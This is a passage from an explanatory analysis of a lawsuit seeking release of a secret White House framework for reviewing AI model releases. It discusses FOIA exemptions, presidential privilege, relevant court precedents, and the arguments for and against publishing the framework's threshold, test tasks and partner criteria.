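These positions may be consistent. Part of the framework might reveal the classified threshold, and the official might have been speaking loosely. Executive Order 13526 also allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement. A court probably would not treat an anonymous remark to a reporter as binding on the government, but it might give more weight to how officials sent the 28 messages. Staff generally cannot send classified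 information to people without clearances or over ordinary email, so if the messages went to company inboxes, the government will need to explain what information in them was classified and when it was classified.

The government has a stronger case for withholding the May 24 draft order under Exemption 5, because it is a draft and includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But it is also the only record the government offered on the legal basis for the framework and Gold Eagle. The published order refers only to the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general. An agency might not need a specific statute to invite companies to a voluntary review, but if that is the government's position, it could say so in a sentence without releasing the draft.

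Exemption 5 fits the finished framework less well. In NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not normally protect an agency's final decisions or the policies it actually applies. The exemption also covers only documents within or between agencies. In Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users (2001), the Court refused to apply it to papers that Indian tribes had sent the department while seeking a benefit for themselves. The AI companies that reviewed the framework also had their own interests, so the group can argue that it was no longer an internal government document.

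The government also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which protects advice to the president and his close advisers and can cover final documents as well as drafts. It may be the hardest of the Exemption 5 claims to defeat. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that in a separate lawsuit over a legal memo on boat strikes, a federal judge this fall rejected claims of attorney-client and deliberative privilege but was still considering the presidential claim. The group's best precedent is Center for Effective Government v. Department of State (2013), in which a federal district judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated widely within the government. She criticized governing by "secret law", but her decision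 does not bind other judges on the court, and the government could more easily distinguish the case if the framework were classified.

### Reasons for and against publishing the rules

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a sound reason to withhold test tasks. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The case for withholding the threshold is less clear, because developers who knew it might train models to score just below it, but without it they can't tell when to ask for a review.

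Hickok objects that smaller companies, academics and journalists cannot find out what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. The order eases this problem for developers by letting any of them ask whether its model is covered. But a startup told that its model is covered could not check that answer, and would be negotiating with companies that had already seen the framework.

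The concern about favoritism mainly involves the trusted partners. Early access is commercially valuable because a security company that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can find flaws in its customers' software first and sell that service. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has used regulation to set companies against one another for favorable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies. The court papers do not show that any company became a partner through favoritism. But outsiders could not tell an honest selection from a corrupt one, and publishing the criteria would at least let a rejected company argue that it met them.

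There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so someone sympathetic to the administration could also argue against publishing rough rules that might harden into a standard once companies had built their procedures around them. The Congressional Research Service observed in July that the order left it unclear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and the framework's reported definitions are vague. These uncertainties are a good reason to label the framework provisional but a weak reason to hide it, because officials have the most room for favoritism when the rules are vague. California already requires large developers to publish their own risk frameworks, although their methods are just as unsettled, and the UK AI Security Institute publishes named results along with the limits of its tests.

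The American testing center used to do something similar. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking in August why its reports on AI systems were no longer public. This makes secrecy about the framework matter more, because outsiders could have inferred some of the rules from published findings. Publishing the rules would at least let them judge the procedure.

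Few critics want everything released. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president on September 9, asks for publication but accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. A redacted version could disclose the length of the review, the offices that take part, the confidentiality terms, the limits on developers' own staff and the criteria for partners, while withholding the threshold and anything that revealed the test tasks.

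### What the court has yet to decide

By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the framework is properly classified, whether the 2015 act covers it, or whether the partners' names are confidential business information. The October letter therefore states the government's position and is not a precedent. The Washington court has held in two earlier cases that Protect Democracy is an organization that mainly disseminates information, which would help it get expedited processing but has no bearing on the exemptions.

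If the group contests the index, the government will normally have to file sworn statements explaining each exemption. Judges give these statements considerable weight when national security is involved, which favors the government on Exemption 1, but less weight when they merely repeat the wording of an exemption. Judges must also consider separately whether an agency could release part of a record. They may read the records in private, including the framework, which is only seven pages long.
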